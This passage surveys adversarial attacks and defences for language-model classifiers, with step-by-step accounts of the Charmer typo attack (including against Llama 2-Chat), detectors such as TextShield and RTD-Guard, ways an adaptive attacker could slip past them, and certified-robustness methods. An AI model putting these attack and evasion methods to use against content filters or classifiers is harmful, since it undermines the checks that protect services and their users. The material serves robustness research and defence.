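The balanced encodings lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points on average. The loss was 3.9 points on MRPC but 15.5 on the inference dataset MNLI, where the answer often depends on the exact wording. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset with two labels, worst-case accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing. The guarantee is most useful for tasks such as sentiment classification, where a text usually contains several clues to the correct label. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, worst-case accuracy was 80.7%.

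### When the attacker ignores the letter restrictions

Both defences assume that the attacker respects restrictions on which letters may change. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested what happens without them. Their score-based attack, Charmer, works in four steps:

1. It puts a space at each position in the text, both in place of existing characters and between them, and records how much each change favours a wrong label.
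2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. At each of these positions, it tries every available character as well as deletion, and keeps the single edit that favours a wrong label most.
4. It repeats these steps until the answer changes or it has made ten edits (20 on AG News).

Typos can fool chat models as well as small encoders. A faster version of Charmer succeeded in 95.47% of its attempts against an undefended Llama 2-Chat 7B on SST-2, with an average of 2.55 edits.

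Abad Rocamora and colleagues then attacked BERT with each of the two defences. They started with all five restrictions from the earlier studies and lifted one at a time. The success rate is the share of correctly classified SST-2 sentences for which Charmer found a version that changed the answer:

| What the attacker may do | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
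|---|---|---|
| Only edits that meet all five restrictions | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Also edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Also edit words shorter than four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Also change the last character of a word | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Also change the first character of a word | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
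| Any edit | 100% | 100% |

Without restrictions, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat the recogniser and 1.47 to defeat BERT alone, so adding the recogniser made the classifier slightly easier to fool.

The design of the encodings suggests why they fail so abruptly. A digit or punctuation mark inside "terrible" produces a string that is not a permitted typo of any word, so the encoding replaces it with the mask symbol and the classifier loses the word. A space can split the word into two strings, each with its own code. People can still read the word easily after either change.

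These results are consistent with Jones and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only the typos they specified. But the results undermine the assumption that defenders need to worry only about those typos. Spammers, for instance, have no reason to leave the first letter of a word unchanged.

Unrestricted edits can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning "not" into "now". Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that a word may lose its meaning if the sentence keeps its own, but they measure this with a sentence encoder, which can miss such a reversal. Some of the successes in the last row may therefore not be errors by the model. This hardly explains the jump from 0.96% to 98.09%, though, because the attacker in that test still could not change short words or the first and last letters of longer ones.

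A developer could extend both defences to cover more edits. But if the encodings also covered edits to the first and last letters, they would group many more words together, such as "cat", "hat" and "car", and larger groups lower clean accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. Training BERT on Charmer's single-character edits cut the attack's success rate from 64.02% to 20.34%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.43% to 87.20%.

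### Looking for rare words

Spelling correction does not stop attacks that substitute correctly spelled synonyms. A detector instead estimates whether someone has tampered with the text and leaves the rest of the system to handle it. Its detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unmodified texts it flags.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple detection method in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, based on the fact that attacks often replace a common word with a rarer synonym. The method replaces each rare word in the text with its most frequent synonym and submits both versions to the classifier. It flags the text if confidence in the original answer drops by more than a set threshold.

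Word frequency is a weak signal when an attack doesn't depend on rare words. In a later comparison on AG News, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, frequency-guided substitution detected 91.0% of texts altered by PWWS but only 65.0% of those altered by BAE. BAE takes its replacements from a language model, which is less likely to propose rare words.

### Looking for unusual word importance

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, use the classifier's gradients. The saliency of a word measures how strongly a small change to its vector would affect the probability of the predicted label:

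r_i = ∂P(predicted label | X) / ∂w_i,

where w_i is the vector of the i-th word in the text X. The program averages the entries of this gradient to get one number per word. An attack that follows gradients changes the words with high saliency most, so Shen and colleagues expected the pattern of saliency over a text to reveal tampering.

TextShield calculates saliency in four ways: taking the plain gradient, keeping only positive contributions, comparing the text with a neutral reference input, and adding up gradients along a path from an empty word vector to the actual one. A small recurrent network processes each of the four sequences of saliency scores, and a final layer combines the outputs into a single verdict. In a test with an older classifier on AG News, removing any one of the four methods lowered accuracy on attacked texts by 2.5 to 8.9 points.

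Unlike frequency-guided substitution, TextShield has to be trained on attacked texts. Shen and colleagues used 2,000 successful adversarial texts per label and an equal number of unmodified texts. In the main tests, they trained it on three attacks and evaluated it on a fourth. However, one of the four attacks is an improved version of another, GeneticAttack, so leaving out either of these two does not fully test TextShield against a new attack.

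The following results are for a BERT classifier. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial.

| Attack (type) | AG News, F1 / recall | IMDB, F1 / recall | Yelp, F1 / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (word) | 95.1% / 96.6% | 96.6% / 98.0% | 97.5% / 98.3% |
| PWWS (word) | 92.2% / 93.4% | 92.7% / 90.8% | 91.8% / 90.1% |
| Visual (character) | 84.9% / 83.8% | 84.9% / 85.3% | 85.1% / 85.0% |
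| PAWS (sentence) | 80.9% / 80.5% | 80.3% / 80.4% | 80.4% / 80.1% |
| T3 (sentence) | 76.9% / 76.8% | 81.4% / 80.3% | 80.1% / 81.7% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that sentence-level attacks are harder to detect because their changes are more complex and affect meaning beyond single words. This fits the detector's design, since a swapped synonym can give one word unusual importance, while a paraphrase spreads its changes over the sentence and may leave no such word. Frequency-guided substitution had the same difficulty with the two sentence-level attacks, with F1 scores between 60.4% and 70.2%.

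The study does not report false-alarm rates, but F1 and recall allow an estimate. If the AG News tests contained equal numbers of attacked and unmodified texts, TextShield wrongly flagged about 7% of the unmodified texts in the TextFooler test and about 23% in the T3 test. A 23% rate would be too high for most services.

TextShield also tries to repair the texts it flags. It marks the words whose saliency R exceeds

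β · (R_max − R_min) + R_min,

with β = 0.4, and replaces each with its most frequent synonym. If saliency in a text ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the corrector replaces every word above 0.42. The classifier then processes the corrected text. On texts altered by TextFooler, this raised BERT's accuracy from 45.5% to 89.5% on AG News and from 28.0% to 86.5% on IMDB. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on AG News but by 4 points on IMDB. Against the stronger BERT-Attack, accuracy on AG News was 63.0%, even though the detector had trained on examples from that attack.

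### Looking for words that seem replaced

TextShield needs both access to the classifier's gradients and a supply of attacked texts. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs neither because it uses ELECTRA, an existing language model. ELECTRA learned in training to tell which words in an ordinary text were original and which a small model had replaced with plausible alternatives. A word substitution attack makes similar replacements, so ELECTRA can look for them without further training.

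RTD-Guard, named after this "replaced token detection", works as follows:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked text, and compares the confidence in the label c predicted for the original: S = (P(c | original) − P(c | masked))².
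4. It flags the text if S exceeds a threshold, usually 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 30 percentage points.

In one example, the classifier labelled a story about an email scam as science and technology with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became world news, with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the new words, confidence in science and technology returned to 96%. That left at most 4% for world news, so S was at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

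The method relies on the observation that attacked texts change label more easily than ordinary texts when a few odd words are removed. Ordinary texts usually contain enough other evidence to keep their label. The words that ELECTRA scores as least natural in these texts also tend to be names and rare terms, not the words that carry the main meaning.

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with frequency-guided substitution on texts designed to fool BERT. The table shows their detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with frequency-guided substitution first. "Strict TextFooler" is a version of TextFooler with tighter limits on changes to meaning and grammar.

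| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.4% / 97.5% | 91.0% / 98.1% | 65.0% / 98.1% | 64.1% / 100% |
| IMDB | 84.6% / 98.5% | 88.2% / 98.1% | 62.1% / 98.0% | 72.6% / 96.3% |
| Yelp | 84.7% / 99.1% | 88.9% / 97.6% | 62.4% / 98.9% | 79.7% / 100% |

RTD-Guard is also fast. It processed 2,444 AG News texts in 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384.1 seconds for another detector that deletes each word in turn.

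A false-alarm rate of 10% is high when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial, a detector with a 97.5% detection rate catches about 98 of them but also flags 990 ordinary texts, so more than nine out of ten alarms are false. A service that refused every flagged text would reject a tenth of legitimate texts, so a detector at this setting is better used to trigger a second check.

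Zhu and colleagues tested only word substitution. They left out character-level attacks because, they argue, spellcheckers can easily filter them, but Charmer's results contradict this claim. The method also requires ELECTRA to have been trained on the language of the text, so it may fail on multilingual input.

A more serious gap is the lack of adaptive attacks in the evaluations of TextShield and RTD-Guard, where the researchers attacked the classifier alone and then passed the finished texts to the detector. An attacker who knows about RTD-Guard could run the publicly available ELECTRA and use only replacements that it scores as natural, or change more than five important words so that masking five leaves enough of the attack in place. Either approach would make the attacker's search harder, but only a test would show by how much.

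### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can also replace the suspicious parts of a text instead of masking or flagging them. In the scam story, it would have to guess from the context that the attacker had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". In principle, one model could correct typos, inserted spaces and clumsy synonyms, whereas a spellchecker corrects only some of the typos.

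Zhu and colleagues tested a limited form of this in 2026. In one variant of RTD-Guard, a language model fills each masked position with the most probable word. On AG News, this variant and plain masking both detected 97.5% of TextFooler's texts, but the variant detected 95.2% of BAE's texts, compared with 98.1% for plain masking. More natural text therefore did not improve detection. The test did not measure how often the classifier labelled the rewritten text correctly, which is what matters for correction.

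When a language model replaces a suspicious word with the most likely one, it may not restore the original. If an attacker replaces "dull" in "The plot is dull", the model could reasonably choose "simple" or even "good". This is a minor problem in a long review with many other clues, but a single replaced name or number can reverse the answer in fact verification.

A rewriter that can produce any sentence may also rewrite each altered version of a text differently, a weakness that Pruthi and colleagues measured as sensitivity. An attacker who can query the complete system can search for an altered version whose rewrite fools the classifier. The system could be vulnerable to this search even if it had high accuracy on texts prepared in advance.

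### Refusing when the model is unsure

A system that cannot correct a text or confirm that someone has altered it can decline to answer. Any test must then report the refusal rate alongside accuracy.

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, proposed a simple rule for generative language models. Such a model produces its answer one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The rule takes the probabilities for the first token of the answer and calculates their entropy H in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is

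H = −(0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 nats.

If it spreads its probability over three tokens as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is

H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats.

With a threshold of 0.7 nats, the system answers in the first case and refuses in the second. The check adds little computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway and can stop before it writes the answer.

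The entropy of the first token is a useful measure of uncertainty when that token is the label itself, such as "positive" or "negative". It is less informative in longer answers. The entropy can be high because "The" and "It" are similarly likely openings, even if both lead to the same answer. If a model always starts with "The answer is", the entropy of the first token is almost zero, however uncertain the rest of the answer is.

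R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to mark its answers as "sure" or "unsure". The developer first runs the model on a set of training questions and compares its answers with the correct ones. Each training example then gets a "sure" statement if the model answered correctly and an "unsure" statement if it did not. Fine-tuning on these examples trains the model to end new answers with one of the two statements, and the system can withhold any answer marked "unsure".

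Both methods work only if the model shows uncertainty when it is wrong. Suppose an attack makes a sentiment model give the wrong label a probability of 97%. The entropy is then 0.13 nats, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 accepts the answer. A correct answer with a probability of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 nats, so lowering the threshold to 0.6 would make the system refuse the correct answer while still accepting the wrong one.

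Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the model less confident than usual and makes refusal look more effective than it is. Even so, in Yang and colleagues' label smoothing experiments, BERT's average confidence in its wrong answers to TextFooler's texts on SST-2 was 78.43%. With two labels, this corresponds to an entropy of 0.52 nats. An entropy threshold low enough to catch a typical error like this would also refuse every ordinary text that the model classifies with less than about 78% confidence. An attacker can also use more queries to continue after the label changes, until the model is confident in the wrong answer.

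R-Tuning fails for a related reason. It trains the model to express uncertainty using unaltered questions that the model gets wrong, which mostly reveal gaps in its knowledge. An adversarial text usually starts as one that the model classifies correctly, and its subject and style may still resemble the training examples marked as sure. The model also produces its statement of certainty from the same altered text, so whatever misleads it about the label can mislead it about its certainty too.

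RTD-Guard measures how much the model's confidence changes when suspicious words are masked, so it can work even when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If masking those words restores the original label, a confident error produces a larger change than a low-confidence one. Finding the right words to mask remains difficult.

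## Proving that small edits cannot change the answer

A defence may withstand every attack that researchers have tried and still fail against the next one. A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a particular text. Jones and colleagues' encodings offered such proofs because they reduced the edited versions of a text to so few codes that a program could test them all. With most models, there are too many versions to test, so other methods calculate how much the permitted edits could change the model's output.

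### What a certificate says

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model answers correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, 750 of these answers stay correct under a known attack, and a program can certify 600. Accuracy under the worst permitted attack is then between 60% and 75%. The 150 texts that withstood the attack but were not certified may be safe, with the proof too crude to show it, or the attack may have missed an edit that works.

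A certificate covers only the permitted edits, which may not preserve the text's meaning. If an edit turns "not" into "now", the certificate may guarantee an answer that is no longer right. A certificate also does not show that the original answer was right, since a model that labels every review "positive" would be certified on every text.

A system may receive a text that someone has already altered. If an attacker can make at most two character edits, the original is at most two edits away from the received text. A certificate for the received text therefore guarantees that the original would have got the same answer. With synonym lists, this guarantee holds only if every permitted replacement is also permitted in reverse, so if "movie" can replace "film", "film" must also be able to replace "movie".

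### Interval bound propagation

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word with one of up to eight near neighbours. IMDB film reviews then have a median of 10^31 possible versions. Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds for each number in the network across all these versions, without testing them individually.

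In an invented example, a review consists of the single word "dull", and the permitted replacements are "boring", "tedious" and "flat". The word vectors are (0.6, 0.3) for "dull", (0.8, 0.2) for "boring", (0.7, 0.5) for "tedious" and (0.4, 0.4) for "flat".

1. The program finds the smallest box that contains all four vectors. The first coordinate x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the second, x_2, between 0.2 and 0.5.
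2. The network's first layer computes h_1 = 2x_1 − x_2 and h_2 = x_1 + x_2. The lowest possible h_1 combines the lowest x_1 with the highest x_2, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The highest is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. In the same way, h_2 lies between 0.6 and 1.3.
3. The last layer computes s = h_1 − h_2 + 0.5, and the model labels the review negative if s is above zero. The bounds on s are 0.3 − 1.3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.3.

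The lower bound is below zero, so the program cannot certify the answer. But the actual scores of the four words are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, all above zero, so no replacement changes the label. If the constant in the last layer were 1.1 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be 0.1 and the proof would succeed.

The bounds are too loose for two reasons. First, the box contains points that are not words, such as (0.4, 0.5), where s is −0.1. Second, the program combines the lowest h_1 with the highest h_2, although h_1 is lowest only when x_1 is 0.4 and h_2 is highest only when x_1 is 0.8. The true scores span 0.8, the scores over the whole box span 1.0, and the calculated bounds span 1.8.

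This error can compound because each further layer starts with intervals that are already too wide. If every layer made them 1.8 times wider than necessary, they would be more than 1,000 times too wide after 12 layers, the depth of BERT-base. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth and yield no usable certificate for BERT.

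In a longer text, every word gets its own box, and a single calculation covers all combinations of replacements. Networks need special training for the bounds to be useful. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max,

where L is the ordinary loss, L_max is the highest loss that the bounds allow, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. They shrank the boxes to single points at the start of training and gradually enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the program draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into tighter ones. Without it, certified accuracy on IMDB never exceeded 52.2%, close to what guessing achieves with two labels.

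The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under GeneticAttack, which could use only the same replacements. On SNLI, the attacker could change only the hypothesis.

| Dataset and model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | With random replacements added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
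| IMDB, convolutional network | With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, recurrent network | With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | With interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the networks trained with interval bounds, the two figures give the worst-case accuracy to within about two points. For the network trained with random replacements, it could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. The recurrent network did worse than the convolutional one, plausibly because it processes a review word by word and looseness in the bounds accumulates with each step.

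The guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network and from 83% to 79% for the SNLI model. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Calculating certificates for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Voting over random variants

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. The system creates many random variants of a text, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common label. An attacker's edit affects only some of the variants, which limits how far the vote can shift. Since the proof uses only the classifier's outputs, it also works for BERT.

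*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates the variants by randomly replacing words with similar ones. Suppose the system draws each replacement from a set of 100 words, and the sets for "film" and "movie" share 99 words. If the attacker swaps one for the other, 99% of the draws can stay the same. After 20 such swaps, 0.99^20, or 81.8%, of the variants can stay the same, so at most 18.2% of the votes can change. With an overlap of 90%, up to 87.8% of the votes could change, so the vote could not guarantee that the answer stays the same.

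The sets therefore have to overlap heavily, so each must include many words that are not close synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER because its random replacements connect many words with unrelated meanings. In that paper's comparison, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper's own method, CISS, had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

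RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides randomly chosen words instead of replacing them. A changed word can affect a masked copy of the text only if it is visible in that copy. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) that RanMASK needs no assumption about how the attacker finds synonyms.

If each variant of a 40-word text leaves four words visible and an attacker changes two words, both changed words are hidden with a probability of (36 · 35) / (40 · 39), or 80.8%. At least one is therefore visible in 19.2% of the variants. With three changed words, at least one is visible in 27.7%.

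Suppose the leading label holds at least 75% of the votes. The simplest bound assumes that every variant with a visible change switches from the leading label to a rival. After two changes, the leading label keeps at least 55.8% of the votes, so the answer is certified. After three, it might keep only 47.3%, so the proof fails. The answer may still be safe, because a visible change does not always change the vote.

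Even a unanimous vote could certify no more than six changed words in this text, because at least one of seven changed words would be visible in 55.2% of the variants. Hiding more words raises this limit. With two words visible, three changes would affect only 14.6% of the variants, but the classifier would have to judge each variant by those two words. This is a serious problem for natural language inference, where a single hidden word can decide the answer.

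There are 91,390 ways to choose four words out of 40, too many to run in practice, so the system estimates the vote from a sample. With 1,000 sampled variants, about 78% must vote for the leading label to establish with 99% confidence that its share of all variants is at least 75%. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

Sampling also makes smoothing require a lot of computation. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the underlying classifier, so the system has to take a vote on every text, attacked or not. The DiffuseDef experiments suggest that running BERT on a thousand variants of a 256-token text would take 46 trillion arithmetic operations, about 170 times as many as DiffuseDef needs. A smaller sample takes less computation, but the leading label then needs a larger share of the votes for the guarantee to hold.

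### Limits on character edits

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied interval bounds to character substitutions as well as synonyms. Insertions and deletions are harder to cover because they change the length of the text, while each box belongs to a fixed position. Substitutions are also a problem if any character may become any other, because the box at each position must then contain the whole alphabet, and the boxes together contain every possible text of that length.

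A program can avoid this by running the network's first layers on every text that is one edit away and drawing the box afterwards. But an AG News text can have up to 85,686 such texts around it. Running the complete classifier on all of them takes about as long as this method and gives an exact answer instead of a bound.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, calculates how much a single edit can change the model's preference between two labels. It measures edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Let g be the model's score for the predicted label minus its score for a rival. If one edit can change g by at most G, the number of edits that the certificate covers is

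k = g / G, rounded down.

Suppose the predicted label's score exceeds a rival's by g = 2.7, and each edit can lower that difference by at most G = 1. After two edits the difference is still at least 0.7, but three could make it negative, so k, the number of edits guaranteed not to make this rival win, is 2. The program repeats the calculation for every rival label and uses the smallest k.

For a network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three factors:

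G = ‖w_y − w_r‖ · M(K) · M(E)

M(E) limits how much one edit can change the character vectors. An insertion or deletion adds or removes a vector, and a replacement exchanges one vector for another, so M(E) is the larger of two values: the length of the longest vector and the greatest distance between any two vectors. M(K) limits how much the convolutional layer can amplify the change. The remaining factor is the size of the difference between the output weights w_y and w_r of the two labels.

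Ordinary training leaves G far too large. On SST-2, it was between 130 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured vector size, and they could not certify any text. They therefore divided each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. In the table below, "worst case" for one edit is the exact accuracy, found by testing every neighbour. Testing every neighbour was too slow for two edits, so the table gives accuracy under the Charmer attack, which may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

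| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: worst case | One edit: certified | Two edits: Charmer | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

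Except on the small set of news articles, the certificates miss many texts that are safe. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. On IMDB, interval bounds certified 61.50% of the texts at one edit, almost twice as many as LipsLev, but they cannot handle two edits. LipsLev is much faster because it runs the network only once. For the AG News model, it took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for testing every neighbour.

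The loss of clean accuracy is a greater obstacle. On separate SST-2 data, similar networks scored 86% to 89% after ordinary training but only 63% to 67% with the limit on G. A classifier that gave every text the same label would score about 56%. All these networks have a single convolutional layer. The method does not extend directly to transformers such as BERT, because their tokenisers merge characters into larger units and standard attention has no finite G that holds for every input.

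### Growth bounds

Two newer methods limit how steeply a network's output can change with its input vectors. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is at least as large as the slope of output F_i with respect to input number x_j, anywhere in the permitted range. If replacements change the inputs by δ, then

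|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

If the output's slopes with respect to two inputs are limited to 0.2 and 0.5, changing those inputs by 0.3 and 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. Training a recurrent network this way took 25 seconds per pass through IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds, and the method adds no computation when classifying a text.

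Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly the slopes change. Their bound is

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where T_ijk limits the second derivatives. For a given network, this bound can never be tighter than the earlier one, because the first sum is already sufficient and the second cannot be negative. Any improvement would have to come from training, which now penalises T as well.

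The "certified robust accuracy" reported in both papers, up to 84.3% in 2025 and 90.7% in 2026, is actually accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of replacement words. Neither paper reports the number of texts for which the bound proves that the answer cannot change, so their certified accuracy is unknown. The 84.3% cannot be a general guarantee against word substitution, since PWWS reduced the same recurrent network's accuracy to 76.8%.

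The two papers also count differently. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts, apparently including those that the model already got wrong, while *S-GBT* counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The last column of the table multiplies the 2026 figure by clean accuracy to estimate the share of all texts:

| Dataset and network | 2025: clean | 2025: under PSO | 2026: clean | 2026: under PSO, as reported | 2026: under PSO, all texts |
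|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, recurrent | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

*S-GBT* reports a gain of 23.4 points, from 67.3% to 90.7%, on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. When all texts are counted, the newer method appears to be about 10 points worse than the older one. Counting this way also puts it behind the older method under PWWS and GeneticAttack, for both networks and both datasets.

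The matrices also cover only part of the model. In the recurrent networks, they describe just the last step in each reading direction, so they do not by themselves limit the effect of a word replaced early in a review. One version of the 2025 method takes its word vectors from BERT and kept 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. But replacing one word changes BERT's vectors for the whole text, and the matrix does not limit that change. The 2025 experiments also included S4, a state space model that processes a text in sequence with mostly linear updates. S4 was much easier to fool, with accuracies on IMDB between 42.6% and 52.6% under the three attacks.

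### Edits that certificates cover

Smoothing can cover more than replaced words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe Text-CRS, a 2024 framework by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, as covering synonym swaps and the insertion, deletion and reordering of words. The table sets it beside the other methods with established certificates:

| Method | Edits covered | Type of proof | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
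| Interval bounds | Any number of swaps from a fixed synonym list | Certain | Small convolutional, recurrent and attention networks |
| SAFER | Swaps from a fixed synonym list | Statistical | Any classifier, including BERT |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of a limited number of words | Statistical | Any classifier, including BERT |
| Text-CRS | Limited synonym swaps, insertions, deletions and reordering of words | Statistical | Any classifier, including BERT |
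| LipsLev | A limited number of character insertions, deletions and replacements | Certain | Convolutional networks |

Like DNE and ASCC, SAFER relies on synonym lists and may not protect against other replacements. Bouri and Saoud list an accuracy of only 9.5% for BERT with SAFER on IMDB under TextFooler, which is consistent with SAFER's certificates if TextFooler used words outside those lists. RanMASK also covers replacements outside such lists, but only when a few words are changed.

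None of these certificates covers free paraphrase or inserted sentences of arbitrary length. A paraphrase can change almost every word, whereas RanMASK could certify at most six changes in the 40-word example. An inserted sentence of 50 characters counts as 50 edits for LipsLev, whose certified accuracy is low even at two edits.

Better bounds alone would not close this gap, because a certificate needs an exact description of the permitted edits, and no one has a complete description of the sentences that mean the same as a given one. Arbitrary insertions are easy to describe, but they include sentences that should change the answer. If a reviewer adds "I watched it again and loved it" to a negative review, a model certified against arbitrary insertions would still have to answer "negative".

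## Defences compared under the same character-level and word-level attacks

Certificates cover too few defences and too few edits to rank the methods described so far, so the methods have to be compared using attacks. Figures from separate papers are a poor basis for comparison, since even undefended BERT's accuracy under the same attack varies widely between studies. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by running many defences against the same attacks, but their results differ on how well adversarial training works.

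### Eleven defences against a limited attacker

Li and colleagues published the first benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, in 2021. They tested ten existing defences and their own, FreeLB++, on BERT models that classified AG News stories (44 words on average) and IMDB film reviews (208 words on average). They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts.

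Many attacks can replace every word in a text if necessary, which Li and colleagues considered too hard for any defence to resist. They limited the share of replaced words to 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. They also allowed the attacker at most 50 candidate replacements per word, because further candidates hardly lowered BERT's accuracy. The attacker could make at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for an average news story and 10,400 for an average review.

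Defences that rely on synonyms had to use a different synonym list from the attacker's. Defences that classify many random variants of a text (SAFER, RanMASK and DNE) had to average the logits over 100 variants on AG News and 16 on IMDB.

The table shows clean accuracy on AG News and accuracy under two of the attacks. It leaves out MixADA, which did slightly worse than data augmentation on AG News, and InfoBERT, another form of adversarial training, which did about as well there as FreeLB.

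| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
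| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Every defence helped against both attacks, but their ranking depended on the attack and the dataset. FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in three of the four comparisons but ranked seventh of eleven under BERT-Attack on AG News. RanMASK ranked first there, perhaps because BERT-Attack takes its replacements from context instead of a synonym list, and RanMASK is not built around assumptions about which words an attacker will use. On IMDB, RanMASK ranked seventh under TextFooler, while SAFER ranked second under all three attacks.

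With 1,000 attacked texts, chance can move a figure near 30% by about three points in either direction, so the table's results for FreeLB, TAVAT and SAFER under TextFooler on AG News are too close to rank them. FreeLB++'s 13-point lead over data augmentation is too large to be due to chance. Data augmentation gained less than two points under BERT-Attack on IMDB, even though it uses advance knowledge of the attack.

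In the 2024 DiffuseDef experiments, which used the same limits on replaced words, FreeLB++'s accuracy under TextFooler was within about three points of its 2021 figures on both datasets. DiffuseDef did far better under these conditions, so FreeLB++ no longer leads.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about typos. Li and colleagues count TextBugger among the word substitution attacks and do not say whether they kept its spelling edits. They used DeepWordBug, which edits only characters, to help choose the limits on the attacker but not to compare the defences.

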